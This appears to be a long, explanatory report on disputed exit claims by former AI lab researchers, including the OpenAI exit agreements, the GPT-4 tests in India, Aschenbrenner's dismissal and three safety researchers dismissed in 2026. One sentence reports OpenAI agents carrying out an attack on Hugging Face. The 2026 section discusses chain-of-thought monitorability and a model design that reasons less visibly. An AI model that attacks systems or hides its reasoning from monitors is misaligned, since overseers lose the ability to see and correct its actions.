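# Claims by departing AI lab researchers that stayed disputed or were weakened by later evidence

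## What departing researchers claim, and what it takes to settle a claim

An exit claim is a factual statement, forecast or warning about an AI developer that someone makes on leaving it or soon afterwards, whether they resigned or were dismissed. The best-known exit claims concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, so journalists, legislators and courts have relied heavily on former employees. Some of their claims later proved right, while others have remained disputed or been weakened by later evidence.

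Google's ethical AI team lost both of its leaders in quick succession. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020; she said she was fired, and Google said she resigned. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. In July 2022 it dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that its conversational model LaMDA was sentient. OpenAI's heaviest losses came in 2024. That spring it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April. Superalignment's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists eight others who had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman. OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in 2026.

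### Four sorts of claim

Departing researchers have made claims about roughly four things: why someone was dismissed, what resources a company withheld, when human-level AI will arrive, and what harm it will do.

A dismissed employee often says that the company's stated reason hid the real one. The dismissal letter can establish what reason the company gave at the time, which helps if the two sides later disagree about that, but it cannot show that the company meant it. Showing that requires evidence closer to the decision, such as emails among the managers who made it, their sworn testimony, or records of how the company treated other employees who had done the same thing.

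Claims about resources ought to be the easiest to settle. A company that divides up its compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) keeps some record of who received what, which could show whether the Superalignment team got the share that OpenAI had promised it. But much of what former staff say about resources is less precise. Leike said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that crucial research was getting "harder and harder", as Silicon Republic reported, and he added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An allocation record could confirm that the team was short of compute, but it could not settle whether safety had taken a backseat, which is a judgement about priorities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, answered that their teams had done "a great deal of work" to release the model GPT-4 safely,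 which may be true without refuting Leike's complaint.

The passing of a date can settle a forecast only if the forecast names a date and its terms have a fixed meaning. These forecasts are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. OpenAI defines it, in Goldman's paraphrase, as autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo, in his statement on his resignation, referred to systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine might meet the first definition years before the second, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different things. No date can settle Kokotajlo's remark to Goldman that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI.

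Even a dated forecast rarely fails outright, because most forecasters give a probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of some year at 50%, another puts it at 10%, and the year ends without AGI. The first gave that outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the second by 1.8 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by about 64% to 36%. If the first forecaster had said 90%, the ratio would have been 9 to 1. A missed median forecast (the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened) therefore counts against its author much less than a missed near-certainty.

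Warnings are even harder to settle. An event can confirm a warning of catastrophe, but its absence proves little unless the person who gave the warning said when to expect it. Many warnings are also conditional. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left after claiming it felt like the 'Titanic* reports an ex-employee's view that OpenAI's safeguards would fail to keep AI under control if the company did not adopt better ones. If OpenAI does adopt better ones and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have been right, or the danger may never have existed.

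### The verdicts

This report calls a claim *confirmed* when a document, an admission or an independent finding supports it and the other side does not contest that support. A claim is *disputed* when both sides have given accounts and no public evidence decides between them. It is *weakened* when later evidence, or the claimant's own revision, makes it seem less likely to be true than when it was made. It is *untested* when the date it predicts has not arrived, or when nothing so far could have shown it to be true or false. A company's answer is *unrefuted* if nobody has disproved it, which does not mean that anybody has shown it to be true.

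Most exit statements contain several claims, and each needs its own verdict, which can change. A claim is not confirmed just because nobody disputes it. For example, Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of about 30 OpenAI staff working on AGI safety remained. OpenAI's reply gave no number. In October, Fortune (2024), which had published Goldman's article, wrote that by August "it had become clear" that around half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left. That sentence no longer attributed the estimate to Kokotajlo. It also described a broader group, because Goldman had noted that OpenAI employed other people on the safety of its current models, whom Kokotajlo was not counting. The estimate may well be accurate, and a staff list would settle it, but Fortune's sentence cites none.

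### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to accept non-disclosure terms and a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reprinted his account in full. Kokotajlo wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose the equity within 60 days if he refused, and he pointed readers to documents and emails that Vox had published.

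Altman conceded the main point within days of Vox's first report, writing that there had been a provision about cancelling equity. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already correcting the paperwork. The Hindu reported his statement that he had not known about the practice and should have. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, then said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", and that the agreement had barred him from disclosing its existence. Fortune (2024) reported Hilton's post alongside Kokotajlo's account and Altman's confirmation.

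The claim about the agreements is confirmed. Former employees described the terms, documents existed, and the chief executive admitted the provision. In June, thezvi objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the terms, which is a weaker promise than cancelling them. But by the end of July, OpenAI had told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

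Altman admitted that the embarrassing provision existed, but not that he had known about it or that it was illegal. Kokotajlo remarked that leaders who had signed off on the policies were now claiming ignorance of them. On these statements alone, whether Altman knew remains disputed. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, that the agreements amounted to "systemic violations" of federal law.

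### GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo's other specific allegation that season concerned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had set up a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review powerful models before their first release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported his statement that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, telling the Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4.

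Microsoft's denial looked fairly credible at the time. Kokotajlo was repeating what "some employees believed" rather than describing something he had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the Times article, included Microsoft's denial, and warned readers hoping for startling allegations that they would probably be disappointed. The public record also tended to support the denial. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that its Indian chat tests began in late 2020 and used "earlier models", and its October 2023 policy document listed GPT-4 among the models the joint board had reviewed.

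One piece of evidence gave Kokotajlo's claim some support. Fortune (2023) had reported that a user in India named Gupta complained in November 2022 that Bing's chatbot, then called Sydney, "became rude" to him. The complaint placed a badly behaved chatbot in India months before Microsoft presented the new Bing, but it could not show which model the chatbot used. Microsoft's policy document did not rule out Kokotajlo's account either, since a model can pass a review before its general release and still have reached some users before that review.

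Microsoft then reversed itself. In a letter to Altman dated August 8, 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the company had first denied the testing, then changed course after the whistleblower's report and press scrutiny. Warren and Trahan (2024) also asked what OpenAI had changed since "Microsoft’s admission" that India had an early version of GPT-4 before safety approval. Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, also reports a denial followed by a confirmation, but places the confirmation after the New Yorker article. The first confirmation must have come earlier, because the legislators cited it twenty months before that article. Neither account quotes Microsoft's confirmation, so it is less certain exactly how much the company conceded than that it made a concession.

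Later accounts agree on the central point and confirm the claim. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, reports that Altman failed to tell his board that Microsoft had run the test without the committee's approval. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 until 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it.

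Nobody had refuted Microsoft's denial in the period between the Times article and the reversal, at most about two months, but it was a mistake to treat the denial as a finding. It would also be a mistake to infer that unrefuted denials are usually false. A reversal makes news, whereas a truthful denial of something that never happened may stay unproven indefinitely, so the well-known cases are weak evidence of how often companies tell the truth. In June 2024 the right verdict was "disputed", allowing for some lean towards Microsoft, and it needed changing in August.

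### Interested witnesses on both sides

Companies have reasons to say little about an allegation whether or not it is true. Anything OpenAI says about a former employee may be used against it in a lawsuit or by a regulator. It also has investors to reassure. WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* says the company plans to sell its shares to the public in 2026. Warren and Trahan said Altman's reported investments, which are worth at least $2.8 billion and include firms that do business with OpenAI, give him a reason to favour fast releases.

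As a result, companies often give an answer that would fit any charge. When the Times asked about the whistleblowers in June 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Goldman got the same sentence when asking about the departures in August. Sometimes a company doesn't answer at all. Its silence is weak evidence, because a company with cautious lawyers would keep quiet about a false accusation as well as a true one. thezvi noted that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave his version of his dismissal, and treated the lack of a denial as telling.

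Concern about dangerous leaks is another, more respectable reason to withhold evidence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking those companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, replied that leaks from frontier labs could be "outright dangerous" and that lab leaders had long supported open discussion of AGI risk as long as nobody broke confidence. thezvi doubted that lab leaders objected only to breaches of confidence. But if Achiam is even partly right, a former employee may be unable to publish the record that would prove the claim, and the company may have a sound reason not to publish it either.

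Former employees have their own interests. Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Sutskever founded his own company. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bets on rapid progress in AI, and Kokotajlo's reputation now rests largely on his forecasts. Equity can discourage criticism, since anyone who still holds a stake in OpenAI loses money if criticism hurts the company. Before May 2024, the exit agreements made this deterrent much stronger, so the silence of people who left earlier is poor evidence that they were content.

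Kokotajlo's refusal to sign suggests he was sincere, because he accepted the loss of his equity in order to speak. It does not show how much he was in a position to know, and he was fairly candid about the limits. He told Goldman that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes after Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023, and he could not speak to the reasons for all of the resignations he was counting.

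An oath helps because it exposes a witness to cross-examination and penalties for lying, but it does not make the witness neutral. Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Musk's legal team had called her. Musk owns a rival AI company. Altman testified the following week in defence of the for-profit structure that the suit attacked. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central question as whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control.

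## Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024

The fullest account of why OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner is his own, given in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that came out in June 2024. Aschenbrenner was not under oath, Patel introduced him as a friend, and he was launching an investment firm at the time. He says the company told him that a memo about security was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI has said little in public except that he leaked information and that the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. These accounts are partly compatible, because a company can have more than one reason for dismissing someone.

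### From the memo to the dismissal

Aschenbrenner belonged to the original Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023. He told Patel that he wrote an internal memo that year calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing key algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom said it was helpful.

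A few weeks later, on his account, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days it was clear to him that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources (HR) then formally warned him for sharing the memo with the board. He said the HR official also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He did not say in which month any of this happened.

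OpenAI later called a different document a leak. A couple of months after the July announcement, which would put it in the autumn of 2023, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent them to three outside researchers for comment.

In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and most of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner did not sign. He told Patel he thought the board probably should resign, since it had lost the employees' trust, but that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

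That spring a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that, he said, quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about progress towards AGI, how much security AGI required and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked what he had done during the November crisis, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI spoke to a couple of his colleagues, then dismissed him. It had searched all his digital records, and he said it found the shared document that way.

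Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, first reported that OpenAI had dismissed both Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. They cited one unnamed person, who said the reason was alleged leaking. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, relayed the story on 12 April, so both men had left by then. Nobody outside the company knew what they had supposedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* raised the possibility that it was Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project that had already been reported in the press. The accusation Aschenbrenner later described did not involve Q*.

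### The company's case

OpenAI officially cited the leaking of internal information as its reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner, according to Goldman (2025). The details of OpenAI's case are public only because Aschenbrenner repeated them to Patel, and he had the most reason to make them sound weak.

OpenAI's main charge concerned the document he had sent to the three researchers. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and "not setting timelines for preparedness". It also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation, because he had not at first remembered who received the document. The company objected to how he had engaged on policy as well, citing a private message he had sent to a colleague months earlier and his conversations with outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about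 his view that AGI would become a government project. Finally, it cited the HR warning already on his record.

A manager could make a reasonable case for dismissing Aschenbrenner. He had sent an internal planning document outside the company. It was sensitive enough that he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and he decided for himself that the rest was safe to share. When investigators asked who had received it, he could say only that he had discussed the ideas with some external researchers. He had also received a formal warning about how he circulated another document, although he had sent that one to the company's own directors. OpenAI guards research worth billions of dollars, and it might well decide that it could no longer trust such an employee with it.

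Aschenbrenner responded to each charge. He said that OpenAI staff routinely shared safety ideas with outside researchers, and that he had checked the document for anything sensitive. It linked to some internal slides, but he said outsiders could not open the link. He said he had shared the document openly from his work account, and had forgotten who received it because the matter seemed trivial and was more than six months old. On the line OpenAI objected to, he pointed out that the Superalignment announcement had already given a four-year planning horizon, which ran from July 2023 to July 2027.

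That last answer is sound, but it covers only half of the line. The announcement had made the date public, but not the claim that OpenAI was failing to set timelines for preparedness, if that is what the second half meant. A company might reasonably want to keep such a criticism internal, although many people would hesitate to call it a secret.

### OpenAI's reply in July 2024

OpenAI did not answer Aschenbrenner's claims for about a month. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that the company had not responded to a request for comment. thezvi went through Aschenbrenner's account claim by claim and wrote twice that he had "not seen any denials of these claims".

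In early July, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from an employee forum, without reaching the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The story included a denial from OpenAI, which appears most fully in the syndicated copy, Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his descriptions of its security and of this breach. She said the company had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before he arrived.

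thezvi's remark was therefore accurate in June and out of date in July. Both sentences still stand in his post, with no note beside them about the Times story, and a reader who finds the post today could easily conclude that OpenAI never denied anything.

Bourgeois's last point conflicts with Aschenbrenner's account, in which he wrote his memo at OpenAI and the incident happened a few weeks later. That order is impossible if the company had dealt with the incident before he arrived. The Star's shorter version of the story, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), leaves out the sentence about his joining date, so its readers had no reason to notice the conflict.

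Another remark by Aschenbrenner supports OpenAI's chronology for the breach. He told Patel that he lost his job "right before my cliff", the date when an employee's first equity vests. Companies usually set that date one year after the employee starts, and if OpenAI did so, he joined no earlier than about spring 2023. The hacker had broken in early that year, and executives told staff about it at a meeting in April.

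But Aschenbrenner may have been talking about a different incident. The Times, not Aschenbrenner, identified the incident in the podcast as the early 2023 breach. Where he mentions the incident, Patel's transcript has a footnote stating that an item previously linked there "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote names neither that item nor the incident he meant. If there were two incidents, Bourgeois and Aschenbrenner could both be right about the dates, and she was rebutting something he had not said. Nobody has publicly identified a second incident, so that part of his story still depends on his word.

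### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns while he worked at OpenAI, and that the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024, giving leaking as the reason. Goldman reported that the company's denial also covered concerns he had raised with the board, which suggests that both sides agree he took concerns there.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI openly disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal and whether OpenAI's security was as poor as he said. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied that HR gave him a warning, that a lawyer asked about his loyalty, or that someone told him the memo had been decisive. Goldman wrote that the company also disagreed with his claims about the circumstances of his departure. In the Times, Bourgeois only denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to the dismissal and disputed his claims about OpenAI's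 work and security. Unless the company said more elsewhere, it has not disputed his description of the dismissal meeting. This gives his account a little support, since OpenAI has the records and could have corrected him.

### Whether the document was a leak

Aschenbrenner admits sending the document to outsiders, but whether that was a leak depends on the policy OpenAI applied. OpenAI has not published that policy, and without its wording nobody outside the company can tell whether it covered a redacted set of his own ideas.

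OpenAI's confidentiality policy alone would not settle the dispute, because employers often write such rules more broadly than they enforce them. If Aschenbrenner's colleagues broke the same rule every week with their managers' knowledge, enforcing it only against him would be some evidence that the stated reason for his dismissal was a pretext. If colleagues had asked permission before sharing such documents and he had not, the charge would look much stronger.

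Aschenbrenner has offered little evidence that sharing the document was normal at OpenAI. thezvi wrote that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that his outside discussions were within the company's norms. Aschenbrenner said only that he had spoken to a few dozen former colleagues about the case and that all of them had reacted with "that's insane". They were responding to his version of events, and he reported their responses himself. Their reaction suggests that the punishment surprised people who knew the company, but it does not show how often they had sent similar documents to outsiders. The document, the policy, and a few comparable cases would probably show whether what he did was normal.

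### Two reasons at once

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal. If it did, that is significant evidence, because a company has no obvious motive to invent a reason that makes it look worse. But he has produced no letter or recording, and he did not name the person who told him.

Aschenbrenner also described the remark in more than one way. He first said that the security memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal, and that OpenAI had told him it was why this was "a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether he meant sharing the memo with the board, he said he meant the warning he had received for it. Later he summarized the company's position as being that it would not have fired him but for the memo. The three versions are compatible, but the one about the warning implies something narrower: that OpenAI found a new offence, saw a formal warning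 on his record and therefore fired him instead of warning him again.

Suppose that OpenAI would normally answer a first offence with a warning and a second with dismissal. It warned Aschenbrenner over the memo, and months later it found the shared document, for which somebody with a clean record would have received only a warning. He would then have kept his job if either the memo or the document had not existed. Aschenbrenner could truthfully stress the role of the memo, and OpenAI that of the document.

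His own account therefore does not establish that the leak was a pretext. The words he attributes to OpenAI imply that the company thought the document alone warranted at least a warning. Transformer's headline said he was fired for raising security concerns and did not mention the document, though the article did.

On a rather lawyerly reading, Bourgeois's denial might be compatible with this version, if OpenAI sees the warning as a penalty for going over managers' heads and not for the concerns themselves. Most people would take her to mean that the memo made no difference, in which case she and Aschenbrenner contradict each other.

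The memo could also have mattered earlier, by prompting OpenAI to search his records, where it found the document. If managers ordered the search because the memo had annoyed them, rather than to follow up an unrelated leak, the memo helped cause the dismissal even if the document alone would have justified it. Silicon UK, relaying The Information, reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but nobody has said publicly what prompted it. The questions about loyalty and the board crisis make an ordinary leak inquiry seem less likely, but they don't rule one out, since investigators looking for a leaker at a divided company might well ask whose side people were on.

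Aschenbrenner said he had also caused friction by pressing the leadership to keep its public commitments and by questioning whether OpenAI should build AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He admitted that he had annoyed people, and said it would have been reasonable for the company to tell him that it no longer trusted him to follow its line. On this view, the memo, the unsigned letter and the document all stemmed from one disagreement, and the decision to dismiss him may not have rested on any one of them.

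thezvi thought the timing looked suspicious too. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his equity was due to vest, then offered him the equity, worth nearly a million dollars, if he signed its exit agreement. thezvi presumed that the company had chosen the moment to gain leverage over him. But an employer that has decided to remove someone also saves money by acting before the vesting date, whatever its reason for removing them. His refusal to sign does suggest, as Kokotajlo's did, that he wanted to be able to speak freely.

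Whether the memo contributed to the dismissal remains disputed. It probably did in the narrow sense that his record counted against him, because employers usually consider a past formal warning when deciding on a new penalty. This assumes he received the warning, as he says and OpenAI has not denied. The stronger claim, that OpenAI used the document he shared as an excuse to punish a whistleblower, needs evidence of how managers would have treated a well-liked colleague who had shared the same thing.

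### Izmailov, and what came out later

Izmailov's case might have provided that comparison. If OpenAI dismissed him for a similar disclosure without an earlier warning, its claim that it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking would be more credible. But what Izmailov allegedly disclosed has never become public. He seems not to have given a public account, and Aschenbrenner did not mention him when describing his own dismissal to Patel. The only known basis for the allegation is Woo and Palazzolo's single source. Izmailov's apparent silence means the case is not a two-sided dispute, but it does not amount to an admission.

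Reporting in 2025 added more about Aschenbrenner's reputation than about his dismissal. Some former colleagues described him to Goldman as abrasive or politically clumsy, while Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time, praised his readiness to take responsibility for neglected work. Several researchers told her that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many graphics processors OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard it. Both men denied this through spokespeople. If the exchange did take place, OpenAI had more reason to worry about Aschenbrenner's discretion than he has acknowledged, but Goldman wrote that the alleged remark was unrelated to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner declined to comment for her article.

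Aschenbrenner does not appear to have sued OpenAI, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had urged him to consult a lawyer. A lawsuit might have forced the company to hand over its HR file on him and let his lawyers question whoever conducted the final meeting.

The closest thing to sworn evidence about the dismissal is indirect and came from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, who was on the board that removed Altman, described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". If Toner is right, it is more plausible that the leadership was angry when an employee took a security complaint straight to the board. But neither was speaking about Aschenbrenner, and both had left the board months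 before OpenAI dismissed him.

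## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an inquiry into a leak about the design of its newest model. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that the company objected to their safety work and their contacts with outside researchers. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the employees have described the charges in more detail than the company has. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October and later that month published the fullest account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

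### Monitorability and the design of Astra

In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, and its "monitorability" is how well people or other software can tell from it what a model is doing and why. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

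The newsletter Understanding AI describes two weaknesses in the method. Nobody has shown that the written text fully reflects how a model thinks, and bad training could teach a model to write reasoning that hides its aims. But developers have few practical alternatives. Much of what investigators know about the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, comes from the chains of thought of the OpenAI agents that carried it out.

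Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down than a conventional language model can. A conventional model passes information forward through a stack of layers, produces a token (a word or part of a word), and starts again. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which a later layer passes information back to an earlier one, so the model goes through some layers at least twice before it produces the next token.

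OpenAI acknowledged the effect in Astra's system card, its safety report on the model. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes the card's finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that other model succeeded 10% of the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 49% of the time. Smarter models may write less anyway, so the looped design may not explain all of the change.

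Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in September that the depth of computation in the company's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That is a fair reply to anyone who thought Astra had abandoned readable reasoning, but it doesn't address the worry that later models will loop much more. Pachocki said he shared the general concern about monitorability.

Astra's internal design was a trade secret, but it also mattered for judging the model's safety. A model that runs through its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory, so a competitor that learned how OpenAI did this could build a cheaper or stronger model. Anyone judging how much Astra's written reasoning leaves out would want to know how much computation it does between tokens, which depends on the design. An employee who discusses this risk in any detail with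 an outside specialist will therefore soon come close to revealing the secret. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in October, when it gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. It still told employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff, citing a high risk of leaks.

### The leak investigation

During the summer, some employees of AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer and write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people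 from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had agreed to allow. OpenAI made Korbak METR's main technical contact, and METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of METR's work caused some friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR might not get enough access.

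Wang, a program manager on the safety team, was better known for supporting a slowdown in the most advanced AI development. She was one of more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies who signed an open letter in July calling for one. According to the three researchers, she also coined the word "pacing" for such a slowdown.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak, and its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, along with others. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him.

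The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them.

Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material, and told the Journal that he takes confidentiality very seriously and never shares such information with reporters. If that is true, it clears him of the leak, but it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI told him more than they should have. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Because he had worked with the logs as its contractor and knew its staff well, the hire suggests that METR did not believe he was the leaker, though it may have had no more evidence than anyone else.

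### The reasons each researcher heard

All three say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. In posts on 8 October and later to the Journal, they gave their accounts of what it told them in person. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quote the posts at length.

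| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public remarks on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much" to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and shared no secrets | The same remark about Signal |
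| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access and failed to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak's case depends partly on what "the way I communicated" meant. He wrote on X that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or done, or when. But the Journal reported that, according to both him and Balesni, company leaders had cited disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them, which is a fairly important detail. The two accounts are consistent if Korbak meant only that nobody had identified a particular message or secret. In that case, OpenAI may have objected to his use of disappearing messages, regardless of what they contained.

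An employer can reasonably care which channel its staff use for work. Korbak was handling the records of a serious security failure, and self-deleting messages leave the company unable to check what its representative told an outside investigator. Korbak replied that people in Silicon Valley regard the setting that deletes messages as a "basic security best practice". It does protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but that doesn't make it suitable for every conversation about an employer's secrets, particularly when the employer has provided Slack for them. But if OpenAI's staff and managers routinely used Signal for work, enforcing the rule against these two would look selective.

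Disappearing messages also make it harder to settle whether either man disclosed a secret. OpenAI may be unable to prove the accusation, and neither man can produce the complete conversation to rebut it.

Balesni says OpenAI allowed him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and OpenAI has not publicly disputed this. Such permission would answer a charge of unauthorized contact, but it would not necessarily cover everything they discussed or allow him to use Signal.

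Wang's account is the most detailed. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, that it didn't, and that her phone's mail app combined the two inboxes, so she could not tell them apart. She says that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

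She told the Journal that OpenAI accused her of accessing the inbox "repeatedly", but she describes a single mistake. A shared mail app might have opened or downloaded the executive's messages many times without her intending it, so a server log could show repeated access even if she did nothing wrong. Or she may have opened more emails than she has mentioned. The log would probably show which explanation is right, because it should record which messages she opened and when.

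### What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI did not name the three in its first statement, on 1 October. It said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and had acted outside established procedures. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to thezvi, which quotes the statement and the Journal's report, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

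On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its oversight bodies, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter they denied being the source of The Information's story. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and had acted "within the working norms of the time".

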